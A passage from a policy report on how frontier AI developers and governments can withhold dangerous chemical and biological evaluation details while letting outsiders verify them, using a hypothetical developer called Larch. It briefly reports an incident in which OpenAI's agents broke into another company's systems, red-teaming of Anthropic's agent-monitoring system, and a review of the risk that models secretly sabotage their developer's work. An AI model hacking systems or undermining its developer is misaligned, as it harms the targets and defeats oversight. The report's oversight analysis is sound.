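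The November elections changed the prospects for a federal standard, but the outcome is still uncertain. Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expect the mixture of state laws to continue but think a federal standard is possible. Londono (2026) points out in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that any bill would have to survive a veto from a president who favours light regulation. Illinois has enacted its own law on transparency and safety frameworks, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

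Under another, less noticed exception, SB 53 doesn't apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body. If a federal agency tested Larch 4 under a contract that kept the results secret, Larch might be able to leave those results out of its California report.

There is no public sign that any authority has taken action over a redaction. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November 2026 for allegedly misleading and endangering the public, after serving a subpoena in September. His office's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) describes the case as one about cybersecurity incidents and inadequate safeguards, but the lawsuit does show that the state is willing to take a large developer to court.

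A case about a redaction would be harder to start. Officials would need the hidden text to tell whether the redaction was necessary, and they would have little reason to ask for it unless an employee complained.

### What the British and American institutes publish

In May 2024, the UK AI Security Institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, published results for five large models, which it identified by colour instead of name. It reported that, on more than 600 private chemistry and biology questions, several of them did about as well as people with PhD-level training. Readers could learn how capable leading models were as a group, but not which companies had the most work to do on safeguards.

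The institute has said that it keeps details of its methods confidential so that nobody can manipulate the tests, and withholds results that are commercially sensitive or bear on national security. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 also concentrated on trends and found, among other things, that AI made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for a difficult laboratory task.

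In late 2024 the British and American institutes were more open about two models they tested together, which they named as Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. For biology, the American institute used a public benchmark, so it could publish scores for each type of task and describe the software available to the model.

The US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. Its job includes leading unclassified evaluations of national security risks, with biosecurity and chemical weapons among the priorities. In September 2025, it published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which named every model and gave scores on individual benchmarks. But the evaluation mostly covered general ability, cost, security and censorship, so it is weak evidence of how openly CAISI would report on chemical or biological weapons.

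| Publication | Models | Scores | Methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK update, May 2024 | Anonymous | Compared with human experts | Outline, with private questions |
| Joint tests, late 2024 | Named | By type of task | Detailed, with a public biology benchmark |
| UK trends report, December 2025 | Mostly trends across models | Mostly aggregate | Outline |
| CAISI on DeepSeek, September 2025 | Named | By benchmark | Detailed, but not focused on weapons |

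Whether an institute names a model seems to depend at least as much on its relationship with the developer as on the danger. Companies give the institutes early access voluntarily, and might stop if an unwelcome score appeared under their name. DeepSeek's models were free to download, so CAISI didn't need the company's cooperation to test them. In weapons tests, though, naming an open-weight model can be more sensitive than naming a closed one.

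Some government findings reach the public through the developer instead. In September 2025 OpenAI wrote that the UK institute had sent it more than a dozen detailed reports about weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse. The public learned that the institute had tested the safeguards and found problems, but the attacks themselves stayed private. This is close to what the Frontier Model Forum recommends, though it lets the developer decide how to describe the findings.

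### A testing framework that nobody outside can read

The US government has chosen to be much more secretive about testing AI models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. An executive order from June 2026 set up a "classified benchmarking process" for these tests, as JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* reports. The order isn't about biology, but officials could copy the arrangement for biological tests.

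Developers can volunteer to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before release. In August the White House announced that the framework for this was complete. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the benchmarks and thresholds are classified. The framework is not classified, but the White House didn't publish it. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft.

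The non-profit Protect Democracy sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act and received 132 pages in September. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reports that nearly everything of interest was blacked out. The group's lead counsel, Deana El-Mallawany, argued that this kind of secrecy invites corruption and avoidable mistakes. The administration later declined to produce key documents despite an agreement with the group, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

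Governments have reasonable grounds for withholding the test items, and perhaps the thresholds, since a developer that knew the exact cut-off could try to score just below it. They seem to have less reason to withhold who runs the tests, how long they take and what happens to a model that crosses the threshold. These details would be of almost no use to an attacker, and the companies under review have already seen a draft.

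### The Homeland Security report of 2024

The Biden administration handled a report on chemical and biological risks more openly. In October 2023, President Biden ordered the Department of Homeland Security to assess how AI could help people develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The department had to consult AI companies, academics and outside evaluators, then report to the president on which types of model might pose a risk and how to oversee them.

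The department dated its report 26 April 2024. It announced the main findings a few days later and posted a version marked for public release in June. The marking shows that officials cleared the text for publication, but readers can't tell from that alone whether a fuller version exists or what it would add.

One finding was that AI could lower barriers for attackers at every skill level. Another was that gaps in US rules on biological and chemical security, combined with wider use of AI, could make dangerous research outcomes more likely. Publishing the second finding draws some attention to weak regulation, but a general statement that gaps exist gives an attacker little help, and Congress and the agencies could hardly fix the rules without discussing them.

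The report was useful as a statement of policy, but it did not show how well particular models performed. In January 2025 President Trump revoked Biden's order, which had required the report. The public copy is still a useful precedent because it shows that a security department can publish its general conclusions on this subject within about two months.

### Classification

A government institute has less freedom than Larch to decide what to publish, because some of its material may be classified. The 2009 US executive order on classification lists the development, production or use of weapons of mass destruction among the subjects on which officials may classify information. They can do so only if the government owns, controls or produced the information, or if someone else produced it for the government.

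Larch's annex therefore isn't classified merely because it is dangerous. Information about nuclear weapon design is different, because US law treats it as secret from the moment anyone creates it. But if Larch runs a classified government benchmark, the questions and perhaps the results will be classified, and Larch can't publish them even if it thinks the public ought to know. SB 53 would allow Larch to redact them to comply with federal law.

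The 2009 order also forbids officials to classify information to hide a violation of the law, avoid embarrassment or restrain competition. On paper, this rule is stricter than those most developers have set for themselves, but outsiders can't easily tell whether officials have followed it because they can't see the classified information, just as they can't see what is under Larch's black bar.

Classification also shrinks the audience for restricted results. An independent biologist without a security clearance can't review a classified result, however relevant their expertise. If the government's evidence includes both classified intelligence and ordinary test scores, writing them up separately can sometimes keep the scores available to more people.

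### Export controls and the weapons conventions

Export controls can make private sharing legally harder than publication. The US Commerce Department's rules may require a licence to send controlled technical information abroad or to show it to a foreign national inside the United States. The rules mostly do not cover unclassified information that anyone can obtain without restriction.

If Larch is American, it may need a licence to show the annex to the UK institute, even though the institute is the kind of audience that should see it. Publishing the annex to avoid needing a licence would make no sense, and might break stricter rules on military technology. The EU Code addresses part of this problem by accepting redactions that national security laws require, so the AI Office could receive less from an American developer than the Code's general rule suggests.

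The Biological Weapons Convention and the Chemical Weapons Convention forbid member states to develop these weapons or to assist or encourage anyone else to do so. A government would find it hard to defend publishing a usable method under these rules. Both treaties also protect the exchange of scientific knowledge for peaceful purposes, so they don't justify a general ban on publishing biology or chemistry. Neither treaty contains a test for when a paragraph in an AI assessment counts as assistance.

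The treaties bind states, and countries use national laws to apply the prohibitions to companies and individuals, including researchers who run uplift studies.

Secrecy can create a different problem under the treaties, because other countries may suspect that a secret defensive project is a weapons programme. In 2001 The New York Times revealed secret American biodefence projects that some critics thought came close to breaching the biological convention. A government institute could cause similar suspicion if it did not admit that it was running highly realistic tests of AI and weapons. The institute could reduce that suspicion by publishing the purpose of the tests, the rules for approving them and the limits on what staff may do, but not the results.

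### The cryptography findings of December 2026

In late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic faced a similar decision about cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secure. Their AI models had helped find weaknesses in it, and the companies informed the US government. In early December The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency had asked them to pause this research. In a joint statement on 5 December, the companies said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards against their models helping to develop new attacks. They did not announce a pause, and said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public.

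As with Larch's weak filter, the public learned that a problem existed but not how to exploit it. Beyond that, the case is less like biology.

A researcher can prove that a cipher is broken, without revealing how, by decrypting a message that someone else encrypted. The test harms nobody, and a sceptic doesn't have to take a company's word for the result. There is no comparable demonstration for a biological weapon, so assessors have to argue from stand-in tasks and expert opinion, and readers need to see more of the reasoning before they can believe the conclusion.

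Cryptographers can also replace a broken method, although changing every bank, phone and government system may take years. Messages recorded before the change stay vulnerable. Delaying publication therefore helps most if the people who run these systems use the time to switch. In biology, there may be no replacement to wait for, so an assessor who delays publication can't always name an event that would make publishing safe.

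A leaked method for attacking a cipher is easier to exploit than a leaked biological method, because a skilled attacker may need only a computer to use it, while a person with a biological method still has to make it work in the laboratory. However, the worst biological outcomes would kill far more people.

The government's interests also differ between cryptographic and biological findings. The National Security Agency protects American communications and also breaks into foreign ones, so it could benefit from a weakness that stays secret and unrepaired. The weapons conventions forbid the government from using a biological finding in a similar way. A company that reports a cryptographic weakness to the agency therefore has more reason to also tell another competent body, such as the people who maintain the affected standard.

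## How can outsiders check what has been withheld?

In December 2011 a US advisory board recommended that two journals omit some details from two papers on bird flu, but it had reversed itself by the end of March 2012. The board had wanted the details to go to the scientists and health officials who needed them, but nobody had a working way to deliver them. Several organisations have since built channels for sharing withheld details, and some of them also let outsiders check whether the secrecy is justified.

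### The bird flu papers

The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) advises the US government on research that someone could misuse. Holtcamp (2012), in *One Study, Two Paths*, reports that all 23 members voted for the board's first recommendation, which was to publish the general conclusions, so that countries could prepare for a pandemic, but withhold the methods. The journals had no legal duty to comply, but they agreed. *Science* did so on the condition that the government provide a written plan for giving the missing details to responsible scientists who asked for them.

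In February 2012 the World Health Organization (WHO) gathered experts in Geneva to discuss the two H5N1 papers. The Poultry Site's *Consensus Reached over H5N1 Research at WHO Meeting* (2012) reports that the experts concluded redaction was not viable for these papers because it would be difficult to quickly set up a channel that complied with so many national and international laws.

The board met again in March. The researchers had revised and clarified their papers, and security officials gave a classified briefing. Members asked whether a secure channel existed yet, and officials said they were still looking for one, according to NSABB's *Draft Report on HPAI H5N1 Research that May Warrant Alternative Communication* (2012). The board unanimously backed full publication of one paper, and voted 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of the other after some revision.

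NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives the reasons on each side. The majority thought that the revised papers would not enable misuse in the near term and could help health agencies watch for dangerous strains, and that withholding them might damage international cooperation. The six dissenters thought that one paper would directly help an attacker and that its benefits would come slowly. Both groups had read the same papers and heard the same briefing.

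Ken Berns, a board member, told Holtcamp more bluntly that the board couldn't make redaction work because there was no good international mechanism for passing on the details and no agency was willing to run one. In a leaked letter, another member, Michael Osterholm, accused officials of picking the agenda and speakers to get a reversal, according to CIDRAP News' *NSABB wants clarifications in Fouchier's H5N1 manuscript* (2012). The new data clearly mattered too, so the lack of a mechanism does not explain the whole reversal, but both the majority and the dissenters wanted the government to solve that problem.

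The law made the problem hard to solve. If a federal agency had kept the details, anyone could have requested them under the Freedom of Information Act, and the agency could have refused only if they were classified or fell under an exemption. Export controls also complicated matters, because they can apply to a passage once an author removes it from a paper, as the National Academies' *Dual Use Research of Concern in the Life Sciences* (2017) explains. One of the two research teams was Dutch, so Dutch export rules were a further obstacle.

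The board urged the government to build a channel quickly. A 2012 US policy let agencies ask researchers for voluntary redactions, but the National Academies found that no agency had reported using one by June 2017. Perhaps few papers needed redaction, or perhaps it was still unattractive without a way to share what was removed. Epstein (2025) points out in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* that even the 2024 version of US policy covers only government-funded research. It would not cover a private company like Larch, which therefore has to arrange its own channel, preferably before it has anything to send.

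### What an attestation tells a reader

The simplest arrangement is an attestation, which needs only one outside reader. In this public statement, an independent party confirms that it has seen the withheld material and gives its conclusions. Under STREAM, a developer can include an attestation in its model report in place of sensitive details. McCaslin and colleagues mark the criteria where they expect this to be necessary, but developers can also use an attestation for any other detail they reasonably believe shouldn't be public.

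How much readers can infer depends on what the third party is willing to say. Suppose an institute reads Larch's annex.

| Possible statement | What readers learn | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| "We have read the annex." | The annex exists, and an outsider has seen it | Whether it is any good |
| "The public outline describes it accurately." | The outline is not misleading | Whether the tests behind it are sound |
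| "Everything Larch removed would be dangerous to publish." | Larch did not use safety as an excuse for these cuts | Whether the risk level is right |
| "The full evidence supports a rating of 'moderate'." | An independent reader reached Larch's conclusion | Whether Larch showed the institute everything relevant |

The institute should also say how much time it had, what it asked for and didn't get, and whether its own staff disagreed. The public learned much more from the board's 12 to 6 vote than it would have from a bare recommendation to publish.

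A reviewer's favourable statement is weak evidence if the reviewer saw little of the material. Suppose that 200 out of 1,000 safety claims are badly supported, and that a reviewer with full access catches 80% of the bad ones and never objects to a good one. The reviewer then approves 800 good claims and 40 bad ones, so about 5% of the approved claims are bad. If the reviewer sees only a summary and catches 30%, 140 bad claims get through and the figure rises to about 15%, although the favourable statements could be worded identically in both cases.

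An attestation lets the public check Larch, but Larch needs other channels to give the details to people who could act on them.

### Sharing with rivals and with vetted researchers

On 28 March 2025, ten days after publishing its reporting tiers, the Frontier Model Forum announced that its members had agreed to share information about weaknesses in AI models, threats to them, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. If Larch were a member, it could warn the others about the kind of request its filter misses, and they could test their own chatbots the same day.

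This is a good way to get a weakness repaired, but it doesn't work well for checking a safety claim. Rivals have the expertise to spot bad reasoning, but they share an interest in not alarming the public or regulators about the whole industry. The public doesn't see the warnings or learn whether anyone acted on them. The Forum could publish a yearly count of warnings and repairs without revealing much.

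A paper published in *Science* in October 2025 used a channel much closer to what the bird flu board had wanted. Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft and co-authors studied how well the software that DNA manufacturers use to screen orders handles proteins designed by AI. They found weaknesses and worked on fixes with the software's makers before publishing. The article is public, but the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit based in Geneva, holds the sensitive data and code.

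Researchers who want the material apply to IBBIS and state who they are, where they work and what they intend to do with it. A committee of biosecurity experts decides whether to approve each application. Successful applicants sign an agreement that requires confidentiality. IBBIS sorts the material into tiers by how dangerous it is, so someone who needs only the less sensitive data doesn't also get the software. The restrictions can end when the risk has fallen, and another trusted organisation can take over if IBBIS closes.

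The authors therefore don't decide who may check their work, and even critics and competitors can apply to do so. This is a considerable advantage over sending files to colleagues. The case was easier than that of the bird flu papers, though, because software makers can repair software. It also doesn't show that a company would give an assessment of its own product to a body that might share it with critics.

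### Embargoes and sealed copies

Some details need to stay private only for a while. In its November 2012 report, NSABB lists delay as an alternative to redaction, and says it may be appropriate to wait until countermeasures are tested and widely available. For an AI company, the delay can be much shorter. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026) suggest that a company first tell auditors and regulators how its internal models relate to its public ones, and tell everyone else soon afterwards. Their reason is commercial, but the same order of disclosure would suit a weakness that Larch is about to repair.

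A fixed release date may arrive before a repair exists, as with weaknesses in open-weight models, and a condition such as "once a treatment exists" may never be met. Larch could set a date and let an independent body extend it, provided the body announces each extension and gives a reason.

Larch can also use a hash function to prove to readers that it hasn't rewritten the document in the meantime. This calculation turns a document of any length into a short string of characters, which serves as a fingerprint. Changing a single comma changes the fingerprint completely, and nobody can feasibly work out the text from the fingerprint. Larch publishes the fingerprint with its redacted report. When the embargo ends, anyone can calculate the fingerprint of the released annex and compare the two.

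If the hidden text is very short, such as a one-word answer, an attacker could guess it by calculating the fingerprint of every plausible word until one matched. To prevent this, Larch should add a long random string to the text before calculating the fingerprint, and release the string later. An attestation can quote the same fingerprint so that readers know which version the institute read. None of this shows that the annex is correct or complete.

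### Reviewers inside the company

Outside reviewers usually depend on what the company sends them. In an embedded assessment, reviewers work inside the company with access similar to an employee's, so they can look for material that nobody thought to send. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes the first two such assessments. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking part of its system for monitoring AI agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its agents had broken into another company's systems.

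The paper sets out four options for what the public learns afterwards.

| What the public gets | Advantage | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No risk of exposing secrets, so companies agree more readily | No public pressure to fix anything |
| A statement that the review took place, with its purpose and dates | The review is not wholly secret, but its findings are | People may assume that the company passed |
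| A summary of the scope, access, main findings, limitations and recommendations | Readers can judge how much confidence to place in the findings | Readers can't examine the evidence, and the two sides may argue over what to include |
| A detailed report that adds methods, evidence and open questions | Readers can test the reasoning, and other developers can learn from it | More work and delay, and a greater risk of exposing something sensitive |

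An agreement for either kind of report can also include an exit clause, which lets the company block the findings as long as the public still learns that the review took place. Readers can treat a notice without findings as a bad sign if favourable reviews are normally published in full, but they can't infer much if companies often block reports for reasons other than unfavourable findings.

Charnock and colleagues recommend detailed reports at least every three months. The company would have a narrow right to redact sensitive material, but not merely unfavourable findings, and the evaluators would state whether the redactions affect their conclusions. Neither 2026 precedent goes that far. OpenAI could redact any non-public information except an agreed description of the review's scope and terms, though the published report discusses how much the redactions matter. METR states in its wider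 report on several developers, which includes the Anthropic findings, that it left out some supporting context without marking every omission.

These reviews concerned the companies' own use of AI, where the evidence is mostly about computer systems. In a chemical or biological assessment, the evidence itself may be hazardous. Larch's reviewers could describe their methods and access in detail but would have to summarise their findings from the annex. They could at least read the annex in Larch's offices on one of Larch's laptops, so no copy would leave the building.

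### Judging redactions

METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report is one of the clearest cases of an outsider reading material withheld from the public. The report, published in 2025, examined whether Anthropic's models might secretly undermine the company's work, not biology. Anthropic shared existing internal documents with METR and answered its questions in writing and conversation. METR broadly agreed that the risk was very low.

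A reviewer who has read the hidden passages can judge whether they are sensitive and whether the argument depends on them. The reviewer can also disagree publicly, as METR did in 2026 over Anthropic's argument about automated research. That disagreement gives readers more reason to trust METR's agreement in the first case.

No chemical or biological equivalent seems to have appeared by early December 2026. In the nearest examples, SecureBio tested GPT-6.2 Astra itself and the UK institute tried to break OpenAI's safeguards, but neither published a verdict on whether OpenAI's withheld evidence supports its conclusions about weapons. MCNAIR examined a company's conclusion, but only from public evidence. The EU's AI Office may be able to read a nearly complete report, but it has no duty to make its opinion public.

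An outside review of the withheld material looks feasible, since METR has done something similar for other risks. The reviewers would need expertise in both weapons and AI, which few people have.

### Who chooses and pays the reviewer

Larch would probably choose its own reviewer, and might pay for the work. A reviewer who hopes to be invited back, or to get a job at Larch, has a reason to soften the findings. Charnock and colleagues would ban significant commercial ties and any payment that depends on the result. They also suggest rotating reviewers or making them wait before joining a company they have assessed, as in nuclear inspection, banking supervision and auditing. Rotation is difficult when few people are qualified, and each new reviewer has to learn the company's systems.

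A company can distort the result by choosing its reviewer, even if every reviewer is honest. Suppose each reviewer catches 80% of the bad claims in the earlier example of 1,000 claims. If the company can privately ask three reviewers and publish only a favourable answer, a bad claim has a 49% chance of getting at least one favourable answer, assuming the reviewers' mistakes are independent. About 98 of the 200 bad claims then pass, and the share of bad claims among those with a favourable statement rises from 5% to 11%. The company can avoid the suspicion that it picked a favourable reviewer by naming its reviewer before the work starts and committing to publish whatever the reviewer concludes.

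A legal duty to hire a reviewer would make review mandatory but might still let the developer choose the reviewer. Illinois's law requires large developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with it. That is useful, but an auditor could confirm that Larch followed its own procedures without judging whether the annex is right.

### How much the reviewer sees

Reviewers often get little time. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) note in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that the UK institute and Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. They propose three levels of access. At the first, evaluators can question the model but get little other information. This may be enough for a minor update. At the second, they see some of the model's internal workings and get substantial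 information about it. At the third, they have full access to the internals and can retrain the model. This level suits a large jump in ability or a case where the release decision depends on the result.

For chemical and biological risks, the highest level of access is the most informative and the most dangerous. An evaluator who can retrain the model and switch off its filters can find abilities that ordinary questions would miss, but then has a version that would be very useful to an attacker. Larch could reduce the danger by keeping the model on its own computers, recording everything the evaluators do, and giving them accounts that expire automatically.

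Time on site doesn't guarantee access either. At OpenAI, the investigators couldn't question the model involved in the incident, and there was so much material that they had to give much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. Writing down what they didn't know helped the investigators get more time on site. OpenAI had planned for two days but agreed to further visits after early drafts revealed gaps.

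### Leaks

Every additional reader could leak the annex. If each reader has an independent 1% chance of leaking it in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year is about 3% with three reviewers and about 87% with a network of 200 vetted researchers. The 1% is invented, but the comparison is a good reason for Larch to let three people attest to the annex and send the wider network only a summary.

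A court can order a company or an evaluator to hand over confidential documents, and sharing a document can make it easier for someone to demand it. An agreement can require the evaluator to warn Larch of such an order, where the law permits, and to ask the court to keep the documents confidential. Reading documents on site also reduces the risk, because an evaluator who holds no copy has less to hand over.

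### Who gets left out

A small circle of reviewers is safer, but its members tend to know one another, read the same papers and make the same assumptions. If they all believe that laboratory skill is the main barrier, they may not consider cases where it isn't. Larch could ask two reviewers to write their conclusions separately before discussing them. It could also include a specialist who has publicly criticised this kind of assessment, whose agreement would be more convincing than a colleague's.

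Experts from poorer countries are especially likely to be missing from the group allowed to see withheld material. An applicant without a well-known employer is harder to vet, export rules may forbid sharing with some nationalities, and few people can move to another continent to read documents in a company's office. The bird flu dispute showed why this matters. The Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013) reprints a WHO statement from December 2011, which describes an agreement reached that year. Countries where the virus occurred were to share samples, and the recipients were to share the benefits. The research teams had obtained their samples through the WHO's network. If only approved scientists in rich countries had then received the details of the research, the countries that supplied the virus could have lost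 both the information and their reason to cooperate, although they were the most likely to see the first cases.

AI developers don't depend on other countries for samples, but people everywhere use their models, and an outbreak would spread beyond the developer's country. A body such as the WHO could nominate reviewers and vouch for them. Organisations that control access could publish how many applications they refuse from each region, so that outsiders would notice if nobody from Africa or South Asia was ever given access.

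### The dismissals at OpenAI

Outside reviewers also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* reports both sides' accounts. OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

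The three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and said that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that what the company had said about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Outsiders can't tell from these statements who is right. A company needs rules about what its staff send to evaluators, particularly if the material could help someone make a weapon. But whatever the reason for these dismissals, employees will probably tell evaluators less if they think a misjudged message could get them fired, and an evaluator might then never hear about a test that went badly.

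Larch could deal with much of this in its agreement with the reviewer, by listing which staff may talk to the reviewer and what they may share without asking, and by naming someone who can settle doubtful cases within a day. Charnock and colleagues also propose protecting evaluators from legal action for work within the agreed scope and preserving their right to report serious dangers to the authorities. Larch's own employees need the same protection, since they are the most likely to know what is missing from the annex.
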